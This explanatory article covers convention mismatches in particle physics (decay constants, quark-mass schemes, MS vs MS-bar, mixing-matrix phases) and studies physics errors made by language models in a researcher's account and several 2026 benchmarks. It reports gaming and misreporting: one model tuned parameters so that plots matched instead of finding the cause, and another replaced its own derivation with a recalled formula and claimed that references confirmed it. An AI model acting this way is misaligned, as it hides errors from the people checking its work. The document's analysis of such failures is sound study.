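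The notes also change between editions. *Quarks* (Zyla, 2020) describes the bottom mass as a "running" mass in MS-bar but, unlike the 2024 note, doesn't give the scale. *b-Quark Mass* (Eidelman, 2005) lists two bottom masses, one in MS-bar and one in another scheme. The 2026 list in the Particle Data Group's *Reviews, Tables & Plots* doesn't mark the quark-mass review as revised, so the version by Barnett and colleagues appears to be current.

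Quoted uncertainties also follow conventions. *b-Quark Mass* (Navas, 2025) gives the mass as 4.183 ± 0.007 GeV, where the range is a 90% confidence interval. Barnett and colleagues explain that the listings multiply one standard deviation by 1.645 to get this interval, while their own averages use one standard deviation. Treating 0.007 as one standard deviation would overstate the uncertainty.

### The pion decay constant

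The charged pion consists of a quark and an antiquark, and it almost always decays into a muon and a neutrino. The decay rate depends on the pion decay constant $f_\pi$, which is related to how likely the quark and antiquark are to meet and annihilate. Briere, Rosner and colleagues (2026), in *Leptonic Decays of Charged Pseudoscalar Mesons*, define it by

$$\langle 0|\bar q_1\gamma_\mu\gamma_5q_2|\pi(p)\rangle=ip_\mu f_\pi .$$

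The left-hand side is the amplitude for the weak force to turn a pion of momentum $p$ into the vacuum. To lowest order, the width (the decay rate in units of energy) is then

$$\Gamma=\frac{G_F^2}{8\pi}\,f_\pi^2\,m_\mu^2M_\pi\left(1-\frac{m_\mu^2}{M_\pi^2}\right)^2|V_{ud}|^2 ,$$

where $G_F$ is the strength of the weak force, $m_\mu$ and $M_\pi$ are the muon and pion masses, and $V_{ud}$ describes how strongly the weak force connects up and down quarks.

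Briere and colleagues use the convention in which $f_\pi$ is about 130 MeV. Many papers on the low-energy behaviour of pions instead write the right-hand side of the definition as $i\sqrt2\,p_\mu F_\pi$. The amplitude is the same in both conventions, so $f_\pi=\sqrt2F_\pi$, and $F_\pi$ is about 92 MeV. Since $f_\pi^2=2F_\pi^2$, the width formula written with $F_\pi$ has $1/4\pi$ in place of $1/8\pi$. Both constants have the same units, and many authors use the symbol $f_\pi$ for either one.

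Briere and colleagues' preferred theoretical value is 130.2 ± 1.2 MeV. Combining it with $|V_{ud}|=0.9737$, $G_F=1.1664\times10^{-5}$ GeV$^{-2}$, a muon mass of 105.66 MeV and a pion mass of 139.57 MeV gives a width of $2.47\times10^{-17}$ GeV. Dividing ħ by this width gives the lifetime in the first row below.

| Decay constant | Factor in the width formula | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 130.2 MeV | $1/8\pi$ | 26.6 ns |
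| 92.1 MeV | $1/4\pi$ | 26.6 ns |
| 92.1 MeV | $1/8\pi$ | 53.3 ns |
| 130.2 MeV | $1/4\pi$ | 13.3 ns |

The measured lifetime is 26.033 ns. Much of the gap between this and 26.6 ns comes from photons and other small effects that the formula leaves out. Briere and colleagues estimate that these raise the rate by 1.76%, which shortens the calculated lifetime to 26.2 ns. The uncertainty in $f_\pi$ is large enough to explain the remaining 0.6%. Such small effects and uncertainties could not explain a lifetime of 53 or 13 ns.

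The comparison tests the theory only if the value of $f_\pi$ doesn't come from the lifetime. The 130.2 MeV value comes from lattice QCD, which simulates the strong force on a grid of points. It is an average of simulations with three quark flavours, because the available four-flavour simulations used a known value of $f_\pi$ to set their energy scale. Briere and colleagues also calculate $f_\pi|V_{ud}|=127.13$ MeV from the measured lifetime. Putting that number back into their formula must reproduce the lifetime, so this check can't test the theory, but it can reveal a missing factor of 2.

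The same mismatch gives an impossible result when someone uses the lifetime to find $V_{ud}$. Dividing 127.13 MeV by 92.1 MeV gives 1.38, but $|V_{ud}|$ can't be larger than 1. Other wrong results are less obvious. The decay constant of the kaon, a heavier relative of the pion, is 155.7 MeV in Briere and colleagues' convention, which is 1.193 ± 0.002 times the pion's. Dividing 155.7 MeV by 92.1 MeV instead gives 1.69, which a reader who doesn't know the ratio might accept.

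The choice of convention also applies to much heavier particles. Briere and colleagues state their convention on the first page and give the decay constant for the charged B meson, 189.5 MeV, on page 14. Someone who copies only that number won't see any mention of the pion or of a factor of √2.

### One bottom quark, several masses

Experimenters can isolate an electron and measure its mass, but quarks exist only inside other particles. Barnett and colleagues explain that physicists have to infer a quark's mass from its effects on those particles, so the value depends on the theoretical definition. An up quark has a mass of about 2 MeV in MS-bar, but about 350 MeV in older models that include much of the energy of the surrounding strong force.

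An MS-bar mass also depends on a chosen energy, the renormalization scale μ, and decreases as μ increases. Physicists call it a running mass. The values below are all for the bottom quark, and several come from individual studies.

| Definition | Mass (GeV) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MS-bar, at a scale equal to the mass | 4.183 | Navas, main value |
| MS-bar, at 10 GeV | 3.609 | Navas, footnote |
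| MS-bar, at the Higgs boson's mass | 2.60 (+0.36, −0.31) | Navas, footnote |
| Kinetic scheme, at 1 GeV | 4.553 | Navas, footnote |
| 1S, half the calculated mass of a bottom quark bound to its antiquark | 4.65 | Barnett and colleagues |
| Pole mass, from the quark's propagator | 4.78 | Navas, note above the main value |

The Higgs boson decays most often into a bottom quark and its antiquark. To lowest order, and neglecting the quark's mass compared with the Higgs boson's, the width is

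$$\Gamma(H\to b\bar b)=\frac{3G_FM_H}{4\sqrt2\,\pi}\,m_b^2 .$$

The formula doesn't show which definition of $m_b$ to use. The usual choice is the running mass at $\mu=M_H$, about 125 GeV, because this takes account of the largest effects of the strong force. To lowest order, the mass changes with scale according to

$$\mu^2\frac{dm_b}{d\mu^2}=-\frac{\alpha_s}{\pi}m_b .$$

The one-loop formula for the strong coupling is equivalent to $\mu^2\,d\alpha_s/d\mu^2=-b_0\alpha_s^2$, where $b_0=\beta_0/4\pi$, or $23/12\pi$ with five quark flavours. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

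$$m_b(M_H)=m_b(m_b)\left[\frac{\alpha_s(M_H)}{\alpha_s(m_b)}\right]^{12/23}.$$

Navas uses $\alpha_s(m_b)=0.223$. *PDG αs update 2025* (Rabbertz, Huston and Zanderighi, 2025) starts from the group's earlier average of 0.1180 ± 0.0009 at the Z mass, which corresponds to about 0.113 at the Higgs mass. The formula then gives 2.93 GeV. Including the next terms in the equations lowers this to about 2.8 GeV.

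Using 4.18 GeV instead multiplies the lowest-order rate by $(4.18/2.8)^2\approx2.2$, which raises the width from 1.9 MeV to 4.3 MeV. The Standard Model predicts a total width of only about 4.1 MeV for all Higgs decays combined. The 2.60 GeV value in the footnote to Navas's listing comes from measured Higgs decay rates, which is further evidence against using 4.18 GeV here.

A calculation can also start from 4.18 GeV if its corrections match that choice. The first correction for the strong force is about +20% with the running mass at the Higgs scale (2.8 GeV) and about −28% with the mass at its own scale (4.18 GeV). The two calculations agree more closely as they include more terms. Combining 4.18 GeV with the +20% correction is a mixed-convention error, because that correction assumes 2.8 GeV.

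Mixing scales can cause an error even when both masses come from the same table. Barnett and colleagues give averages of 4.196 GeV for the bottom quark and 1.275 GeV for the charm quark, a ratio of 3.29, but each mass is evaluated at its own scale. When both are evaluated at a scale of 3 GeV, the ratio is 4.58. The ratio of two quark masses at a common scale hardly depends on the scale chosen, so it is usually safer to quote than the separate masses.

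Converting between schemes is also less exact than multiplying by √2. For the bottom quark, Barnett and colleagues write the ratio of the pole mass to the MS-bar mass as a series,

$$1+0.10+0.05+0.03 .$$

The 4.78 GeV in the table comes from a conversion that stops after the 0.05 term. Including the last term gives about 4.9 GeV. Two papers can therefore use the same definition and the same MS-bar mass but give different pole masses, so a reader needs to know how many terms each one included.

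### The QCD scale in MS and MS-bar

Physicists also write the one-loop formula for the strong coupling in terms of an energy Λ, the QCD scale:

$$\alpha_s(\mu)=\frac{1}{b_0\ln(\mu^2/\Lambda^2)} .$$

The value of Λ depends on the renormalization scheme. MS, or minimal subtraction, and MS-bar both handle infinities by calculating in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions, where ε is a small number. A typical loop in a Feynman diagram then contributes

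$$\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\pi-\gamma_E+\ln\frac{\mu^2}{Q^2},$$

where $Q$ is the energy of the process and $\gamma_E\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The first term becomes infinite as ε goes to zero. MS removes only that term, while MS-bar also removes $\ln4\pi-\gamma_E$, a subtraction that at least one language model has got wrong.

The finite part that remains in MS is

$$\ln4\pi-\gamma_E+\ln\frac{\mu^2}{Q^2}=\ln\frac{4\pi e^{-\gamma_E}\mu^2}{Q^2} .$$

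This is what MS-bar would leave at the larger scale $\bar\mu=\mu\sqrt{4\pi e^{-\gamma_E}}$. The coupling in MS at μ therefore equals the coupling in MS-bar at $\bar\mu$. Since the coupling depends only on the ratio of the scale to Λ, $\mu/\Lambda_{\rm MS}$ must equal $\bar\mu/\Lambda_{\overline{\rm MS}}$, so

$$\frac{\Lambda_{\overline{\rm MS}}}{\Lambda_{\rm MS}}=e^{(\ln4\pi-\gamma_E)/2}=e^{(2.531-0.577)/2}\approx2.66 .$$

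The ratio doesn't depend on $b_0$, so it is the same for any number of quark flavours. Copying an MS-bar value of Λ into an MS formula makes Λ too large by this factor, but the effect on the coupling is much smaller. At the same scale, the two couplings satisfy

$$\frac1{\alpha_s^{\rm MS}}=\frac1{\alpha_s^{\overline{\rm MS}}}+b_0(\ln4\pi-\gamma_E) .$$

With five flavours, the last term is 1.19. A coupling of 0.118 in MS-bar therefore corresponds to 0.103 in MS, which is 12% lower. That difference is 16 times the uncertainty in the group's average.

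Almost all current work uses MS-bar, so this mistake is most likely with values of Λ from papers written around 1980. The group's review, *Quantum Chromodynamics*, gives the scheme just after the equation for the running of the coupling. The first two coefficients of that equation are the same in both schemes, so you can't use them to tell which scheme a paper uses.

### Phases of the mixing matrices

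The weak force can turn one type of quark into another, and a 3 × 3 matrix of complex numbers, with entries such as $V_{ud}$, gives the strengths of these changes. Physicists can change the complex phases of many entries without affecting any measurement, but one phase remains that makes matter and antimatter behave differently. Its value depends on how they write the matrix. *Rephasing invariant formulae for CP phases in general parameterizations* (Yang, 2025) gives formulas for this phase for nine ways of writing the matrix.

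*Geometric representation of CP phases δPDG, δKM in flavor mixing matrix* (2025) compares the CP phase in the Particle Data Group's version of the mixing matrix with the phase in Kobayashi and Maskawa's original version, and gives a formula for each in terms of the matrix entries. With current measurements, the phase is about 66° in the first and about 88° in the second. In the Particle Data Group's version, the strength of the difference between matter and antimatter is proportional to the sine of the phase, so using 88° with that version's other parameters makes the strength about 10% too large.

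A derivation can avoid the problem by quoting a combination of entries that doesn't depend on the choice of phases. The Particle Data Group's *CKM Quark-Mixing Matrix* (2020) defines one such combination,

$$\bar\rho+i\bar\eta=-\frac{V_{ud}V_{ub}^*}{V_{cd}V_{cb}^*} .$$

Neutrinos have a similar matrix. If they are their own antiparticles, it contains two more phases, called Majorana phases. Some papers write these as $e^{i\alpha}$ and others as $e^{i\alpha/2}$, so the same value of $\alpha$ can correspond to different phases.

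### Why 10% is harder to notice than a factor of 2

Physicists usually calculate the largest contribution to a result first and then add smaller corrections. They expect an early answer to be off by roughly the size of those corrections, so they may mistake a convention error of similar size for a missing correction. The first correction in the series for the bottom quark's pole mass is 10%. If a calculation is off by about that much because it uses the wrong mass, adding another term may seem like a reasonable fix.

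This explanation doesn't work for a pion lifetime of 53 ns, because the known corrections to the decay rate are less than 2%. The size of the error also suggests its cause, since a physicist who finds a result wrong by a factor of exactly 2 will probably look for a missing √2 in an amplitude. The same physicist wouldn't immediately think of $\ln4\pi-\gamma_E$ on seeing a discrepancy of 12%.

A factor of 2 isn't always obvious, though. When two gluons combine to produce a Higgs boson, the first correction for the strong force nearly doubles the rate, so a missing factor of 2 could look like that correction. A 10% error may be easy to find if a precise measurement is available. One would show up at once in the pion's lifetime, but the bottom quark mass measured from Higgs decays has an uncertainty of 12% to 14%. That is precise enough to rule out 4.18 GeV, but not a value 10% below the expected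 2.8 GeV.

The uncertainty printed beside a number does not include the error from using the wrong definition. The bottom quark's MS-bar mass has an uncertainty of less than 0.2%, but its pole mass is 14% higher. As with a mismatched coupling, the error grows with the power of the mass in the formula. To lowest order, the bottom quark's decay rate is proportional to $m_b^5$, so a mass that is 10% too high makes the rate 61% too high. The same error in the mass may therefore be obvious in a decay rate but easy to miss in a quantity proportional to the mass.

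## Recorded errors in model-written physics

Evidence that language models make convention errors comes from the physicist Schwartz's March 2026 account of a long calculation and from benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Schwartz ended up checking every step, so his account shows how errors arise within a single derivation. The benchmarks cover dozens of models and many areas of physics, but they usually grade results rather than the steps that lead to them.

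### Two weeks with Claude Opus 4.5

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles. Its distribution has a kink where the usual approximations break down, and Schwartz wanted a correct prediction there. He chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He gave Claude only text prompts and never edited its files or pasted in his own work, though he passed on calculations by GPT and Gemini. Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks that the three models had drawn up together, and saved each result in a separate file. It had a 20-page draft after three days, but the finished paper took two weeks and 110 drafts.

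Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions even though it could look up its earlier choices in these files. Schwartz lists this first among Claude's weaknesses. When he had Claude compare the draft with its own notes, it often found formulas that didn't match. He doesn't say how often Claude reverted or which conventions were involved.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the calculation depended. Formulas of this type have the schematic form

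$$\sigma\sim H\times J\otimes S .$$

The hard function $H$ describes the initial collision, the jet function $J$ describes particles that travel close together, and the soft function $S$ describes low-energy radiation. The symbol ⊗ means a sum over the ways $J$ and $S$ can share momentum. Claude had taken its formula from another physical system, and the jet function was wrong for this one. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this, but then fixed it with a single prompt to derive a new jet function.

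Claude made two similar but smaller errors, neither of which a conversion rule could repair. It asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz made it start again, it found that the change depends on the square of the momentum perpendicular to the plane of the other particles. Elsewhere, it began a derivation with a formula for three particles when it needed the general one.

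A stray logarithm is harder to classify. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in detail and had GPT and Gemini check them. None of the three seemed able to apply MS-bar correctly, and they couldn't get rid of a leftover $\ln4\pi$. Mixing MS with MS-bar would leave $\ln4\pi-\gamma_E$, so a $\ln4\pi$ on its own suggests a different mistake. Calculations in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions produce a factor of $(4\pi)^\varepsilon$, which many authors absorb into the renormalization scale before they start. Suppose a derivation combines a formula that omits the factor for this reason with one that includes it. The second formula then contains

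$$\frac{(4\pi)^\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\pi+\dots$$

and the logarithm remains after the subtraction of $1/\varepsilon$. That would be a mixed-convention error. But a model that simply forgot to cancel the factor would leave the same logarithm, and Schwartz doesn't reproduce the lines that would distinguish the two. Jet and soft functions usually contain $1/\varepsilon^2$ as well. There the same slip puts a $\ln4\pi$ into the $1/\varepsilon$ term, where MS-bar has none, and adds $\tfrac12(\ln4\pi)^2\approx3.2$ to the finite part.

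Claude may have made other convention errors that went undetected. It had trouble with factors of 2 when it compared its formulas with a simulation, and Schwartz found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the cause of the disagreement. Such an adjustment could have hidden a wrong normalization.

### Strong-prior errors in QFT-Bench

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, their set of 75 problems. Twelve models solved more than 95% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model Schwartz used, solved 85%, and Opus 5.5 solved 99%. Schwartz's experience may therefore be a poor guide to the latest models, at least on problems of this length.

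In a strong-prior error, a model follows a familiar result instead of the problem's instructions or its own derivation. In the main published example, Kimi-K3 solved a problem correctly and then changed its solution.

The problem concerns a force similar to the weak force, with coupling strength $e$ and an extra term in the Lagrangian that contains an angle θ. Under the problem's sign conventions, the part of the Lagrangian that contains the electric field $E$ is

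$$\tfrac12E^2+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\,E\cdot B ,$$

where $B$ is the magnetic field. The task is to find the conserved charge $\mathcal N$ that corresponds to a particular symmetry. The first step is to differentiate the Lagrangian with respect to the rate of change of the field $A$, which gives $E+(\theta e^2/8\pi^2)B$. The second is to multiply this by the change in $A$ under the symmetry and integrate over space. The problem specifies that change as $D\phi/ev$, where φ is a Higgs field and $v$ is its size. The result is

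$$\mathcal N=\frac Qe+\frac{\theta e}{8\pi^2}\,g ,$$

where $Q$ and $g$ are the electric and magnetic charges as the problem defines them.

Kimi-K3 derived this formula, then multiplied it by $e$ so that the first term would be the usual electric charge, and gave $Q+(\theta e^2/8\pi^2)g$ as its answer. The problem had already fixed the normalization by specifying the change in $A$, but the model reverted to a default.

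The reversion would lead to a mixed-convention error if someone used the answer, with its extra factor, in the next step of the standard argument. Applying the symmetry through a full turn must leave the theory unchanged, so $\mathcal N$ must be a whole number $n$. The correct formula then gives $Q=ne-(\theta e^2/8\pi^2)g$. Setting Kimi-K3's answer equal to $n$ gives $n$ in place of $ne$, so electric charge appears to come in units of 1 instead of $e$.

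Liu and colleagues mention two similar cases. In one, a model derived the effect of short-lived particle pairs on a photon in the specified convention, then reversed the sign of the result. In the other, a model used the normalization from a well-known 1983 paper on supersymmetric theories instead of the definition in the problem.

They report the share of each type of error for two groups of models:

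| Type of error | Higher-scoring half | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Strong-prior errors make up a larger share of the better models' failures, mainly because those models make few conceptual errors. The better models still make fewer strong-prior errors in absolute terms. The accuracy figures imply roughly 70 wrong answers in the higher-scoring half and 470 in the lower-scoring half, so strong-prior errors account for about 1% of all answers in the first group and 4% in the second. If we leave out failures to follow instructions, such as omitting the box around the answer, about a third of the better models' remaining failures are strong-prior errors.

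Claude Opus 5 assigned all these labels. Three physicists checked its judgments on 60 responses and agreed with 98% of them on whether an answer was correct, but Liu and colleagues report no such check of its error-type labels. The strong-prior category also doesn't match convention errors exactly, so neither 1% nor 4% is the rate of convention errors.

Some correct answers also depend on a recalled formula. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, the written derivation failed to support roughly 7.2% of a model's correct answers, though the physicists agreed with only 73% of the judge's decisions on that question. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge $c$, a number that characterizes a type of quantum field theory, in terms of a parameter $\lambda$. Its last line of working gives $c=2$, but it then wrote $c=-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2$ and claimed that many references confirmed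 the signs. The recalled formula is correct and its conventions happened to match the problem's, so the answer received full credit.

### An agent with the source in front of it

A model that answers a QFT-Bench problem has no document to copy from. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead gave complete papers to agents, which are models that can run programs and use other tools. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent had to write its own code from a paper's description and reproduce the paper's numerical results.

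One of the papers was on lattice QCD and described quarks by their mass $m$. The agent instead used the hopping parameter κ, which is common in modern lattice software. In the best-known version of the theory, with grid spacing $a$, the conversion rule is

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{2am+8} .$$

The agent therefore reverted to a default when it changed from $m$ to κ, which would have been harmless if it had converted everything. But it misread the symbol $k$ as κ. In the paper, $k$ was the string tension, the energy per unit length of the field between a quark and an antiquark, which later authors usually write as σ. Qiu and colleagues call this a convention mismatch and report that the code mixed incompatible parameterizations.

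Checking units might not reveal this mistake, because lattice physicists often express quantities in terms of the grid spacing, which makes both $k$ and κ pure numbers. For example, the string tension is about 0.05 on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 femtometres. Putting $\kappa=0.05$ into the formula gives $am=6$, or a quark mass of about 12 GeV, which is heavier than any quark except the top. A light quark has a κ close to 1/8. No conversion rule turns a string tension into a hopping parameter, so this step is closer to using a formula from the wrong system than to mixing conventions.

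Another task produced a clearer mixed-convention error, although Qiu and colleagues classify it as an error in implementing a formula. An agent reconstructing a laser pulse left out a step called fftshift. Physicists usually put zero in the middle of a range of times or frequencies, while standard Fourier transform programs put it at the start, and fftshift converts between the two orders. Without it, the centre of the pulse moved from 0 to −500 femtoseconds, and almost all the values in the required range came out as zero. The Fourier transform program's order was correct within the program, as FORM's rule was in the muon calculation.

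In a third task, a missing factor of $i$ in one group of diagrams left the agent with no usable numbers. Qiu and colleagues put sign mistakes, wrong normalizations and wrong index conventions in the same category as the missing fftshift, so the category combines mixed-convention errors with ordinary slips.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%. This score averages partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the agent reproduced a third of the papers. It scored 78% for understanding the method but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data, which counts for 60% of the total. No agent scored above 90% in every category on any task. These results date from March 2026, and OpenAI and the other developers have since released stronger models.

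### Near-perfect scores on unpublished problems

Seven months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. It used 50 unpublished problems from current research, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both cases. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. The team initially counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

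The weaker agents made errors that resemble the one in Schwartz's factorization formula. In one problem, the agents had to find the Page time, a time scale in the behaviour of black holes, in a four-dimensional spacetime. The closest published paper works in five dimensions. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used that paper's formulas without adapting them. Without web access, these two models and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves, which would have been correct in three dimensions, instead of the areas of surfaces. The number of dimensions is a property of the system, not a convention, so in both cases the agents used formulas for the wrong system.

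Having the source sometimes made an answer worse. A problem about particles in a swirling fluid gave their starting conditions and mentioned a related paper. With web access, Opus 5.5 used the paper's starting conditions instead of the problem's. It didn't make this mistake without web access. This is like reversion to a default, except that the unwanted choice came from a document and changed the physics. GLM also made an early sign error with web access that spread through a series of linked problems. It solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without, and Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that series. They don't say where the wrong sign came from, so it's unclear whether this was a mixed-convention error.

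Newer models only partly explain the gap between 34% and 98%. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models on 56 tasks that physicists based on their own research projects. Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. The tasks in the four benchmarks differ in what the model receives and what it has to produce.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it has to get right | Best result |
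|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A self-contained problem that states its conventions | One formula or value | 100% of problems |
| Qiu and colleagues | A published paper and a list of required outputs | The method, the code and the data behind the paper's results | Average score of 34% |
| Chandra and colleagues | A research problem, with or without web access | One or a few numbers | 98% of problems |
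| You and colleagues | A short research brief, with data if needed | Numerical results and a paper that meets essential criteria | 27.4% of attempts |

The two high scores are for problems that were already stated as precise questions. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such questions late in research, after they have chosen a theory and worked out what to calculate. A precise question often also settles the conventions. One of their electrodynamics problems specifies the metric signature, the form of the potential and the values of the constants in SI units. An agent that begins with a research brief has to make such choices itself and keep to them in its code and manuscript.

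### Where a convention error would be counted

Low scores in open-ended research can have causes other than mixed conventions. Physicists read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the tasks by You and colleagues and labelled the reasons for 143 failures, often giving a failure more than one label. Reasoning was insufficiently rigorous in 48% of the failures, 34% showed poor physical intuition, 27% had problems with the literature and 26% involved failure to follow instructions. Mistakes in the physics itself were less common.

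None of those four common labels is specific to conventions. A mixed-convention error would fit best under the label for getting the physics wrong, which covers both subtle mistakes in formulas and a lack of knowledge. A familiar formula copied with the wrong sign could therefore get the same label as an error caused by never having seen the formula. A conversion rule would address the first error but not the missing physics behind the second, so a count that combines them can't show how much checking conventions would help.

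The label also depends on what the grader looks for. A judge using the definitions of Liu and colleagues would classify Kimi-K3's change of normalization as a strong-prior error even though the model's calculation was correct. Qiu and colleagues group the lattice agent's use of κ with cases where an agent fills in missing details with the most common choice. Some of those details, such as how to start a simulation and when to stop it, are not conventions because they can change the result.

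To identify a mixed-convention error, someone usually has to read the derivation and find the formula's source. Few benchmarks include that work. In a comparison of eleven benchmarks, including their own, You and colleagues credited only three with a full analysis in which experts read selected transcripts and papers. They rated the analysis as partial for seven others, including PRL-Bench, a set of 100 physics research tasks, and the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues.

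### Problems that leave a convention out

Benchmark authors try to remove missing conventions, because a problem with two defensible answers is hard to grade. Liu and colleagues gave their first set of problems to Claude Sonnet 5, read the responses, and added the conventions and definitions of notation that some problems lacked. A problem on freely moving fermions now states how to normalize the operators that add and remove particles. A model no longer has to detect that a convention is missing from such a problem, but it can still get the problem wrong by not using the stated convention, as Kimi-K3 did.

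Only after they had finished testing did Chandra and colleagues find that two of their test problems didn't fully specify conventions. They changed the grading key to accept the choices the agents had made. This was fair to the agents, but it means those choices aren't counted as errors. In a longer derivation, the same choice might conflict with a formula from another paper.

The paper-reproduction tasks are closer to ordinary research, since published papers often leave out details. But Qiu and colleagues selected papers that describe their methods fully and don't rely heavily on other references for important steps, so an agent could complete most of a task with formulas from a single source. The lattice and laser errors arose when the agents combined that source with conventions from modern software. Tasks that require formulas from several papers would create more opportunities for such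 errors.

A model can score well on short problems and still make frequent errors in long derivations. Suppose it mishandles the conventions of 1% of the formulas it quotes, and that the errors are independent and don't cancel. Then 97% of problems that require three quoted formulas would be free of these errors, but only 61% of derivations that require fifty. To find the actual error rate per formula, researchers would have to count the quoted inputs in each derivation as well as the wrong answers.

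## Why training on sources that disagree may encourage the error

Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models mix conventions, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. A direct test would train models on physics texts that use different conventions and count how often the models mix the conventions. The experiments below instead use arithmetic with contradictory rules, facts that a prompt contradicts, and formulas applied where they don't hold.

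### Competing versions of a formula

Menzo and colleagues argue that a model trained on the whole literature encounters every common convention, often without a statement of which one is in use. A textbook may state its metric signature in the front matter and then, 300 pages later, print a formula that depends on it. Where sources disagree, the model assigns substantial probability to more than one version of the formula.

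Suppose a derivation needs three formulas that depend on the sign in the covariant derivative: the derivative itself, the field strength and the rule for a quark absorbing a gluon. Either sign works if all three formulas use it. If a model picked each formula independently, and picked the version for a plus sign with probability $p$, all three would agree with probability

$$p^3+(1-p)^3 .$$

This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.73 at $p=0.9$. Even if nine sources in ten shared a convention, more than a quarter of these derivations would be inconsistent.

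But language models don't pick formulas independently, because each token depends on the text before it. The probability of three choices $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2) .$$

If the second and third choices always match the first, the derivation is consistent for any value of $p$. Disagreement among sources can therefore cause the error only if the model also makes too little use of its earlier lines.

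A small lapse in that dependence is enough to mix conventions. Suppose each later formula follows the first formula's convention with probability 0.9, and otherwise the model picks a convention afresh. All three formulas then agree 90% of the time at $p=0.5$ and 96% of the time at $p=0.9$. At $p=0.9$, derivations that start in the common convention stay consistent 98% of the time, compared with 83% for those that start in the rare one. If this picture is right, mixing should be most frequent in derivations with unusual conventions, which would look like the reversion to defaults that Schwartz saw.

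Training should teach a model to infer a document's convention from earlier lines, because most documents keep to one convention and knowing it helps the model predict the rest. Training teaches this less well when the earlier text doesn't show which convention is in use. The page that states the convention may fall outside the stretch of text the model is training on, and earlier formulas may look the same in both conventions. For example, a formula that contains only $e^2$ is the same whichever sign $e$ has.

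In the closest measurement, reported in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the incorrect solutions the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

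When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Training thus filtered out some random errors but not the consistent ones. However, a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, did lose probability.

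A sign convention is also a consistent alternative, and it isn't false, so there is no reason to expect training to remove it. Krestnikov's result suggests that a model will retain both conventions, but it doesn't show that the model will mix them. The experiment scored complete solutions to prompts that gave no hint of which rule to use, and didn't test whether a model that had begun with one rule would switch to the other.

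### The estimate of 46%

Menzo and colleagues turn their argument into a number for the decay of a spinless particle into a fermion and its antiparticle. They count about 15 critical choices in the program that a model would write for this calculation. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean calculation is

$$(1-0.05)^{15}\approx0.46 .$$

With an error rate of 2%, it is 74%. Both rates are assumptions.

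The estimate also covers errors unrelated to conventions. The 15 choices include the sign in the antifermion spin sum, the name of the function that evaluates a trace, and the power of $M$ in the decay rate. A wrong power of $M$ is wrong in every convention. The 46% is therefore the chance of avoiding all errors at these points, and the chance of avoiding mixed-convention errors would be higher.

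A 5% error rate also fits poorly with the paper's estimate of the model's uncertainty. Menzo and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more alternatives. They assume 10 to 30 plausible alternatives at each choice, or roughly 3 to 5 bits of entropy, which gives an upper bound of 45 to 75 bits for the program. If 10 alternatives were equally likely, the model would choose wrongly 90% of the time. If the right one has a probability of 95% and the others share the rest, the entropy is only about half a bit per choice, or 7 to 8 bits in total. The upper bound still holds, but it is far above the entropy of a model that is right 95% of the time.

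Recent results suggest that the best models make errors in fewer than 5% of critical choices. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 research problems set by Chandra and colleagues. If each problem involved 15 critical choices, and errors in those choices caused all four failures, the error rate per choice would be about 0.6%. Because this was a single run of 50 problems, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%. At 5%, the expected score would be 23.

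DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 solved 25 and 26 problems, which implies an error rate of 4% to 5% per choice on the same assumptions. Some of their failures came from using the wrong physics, so their rate of convention errors is probably lower. These figures also count only errors that remained in the final answer, after the agents had been able to run programs and revise their work, whereas Menzo and colleagues estimate the chance that a program is right as first written. Nobody has counted the convention-sensitive choices in these problems, and if there were more than 15, the error rate per choice would be lower still.

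The assumption of independence matters as much as the rate. Menzo and colleagues call it a simplification and consider it reasonable for errors in separate algebraic steps. With 15 choices and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of a calculation with no errors could range from 25%, if no two errors occur in the same calculation, to 95%, if all 15 always occur together. Suppose the model applies its conventions unreliably in one calculation out of ten, making errors at 41% of the choices, but makes errors at only 1% of them in the other nine. The average error rate is still 5%, but 77% of calculations have no errors.

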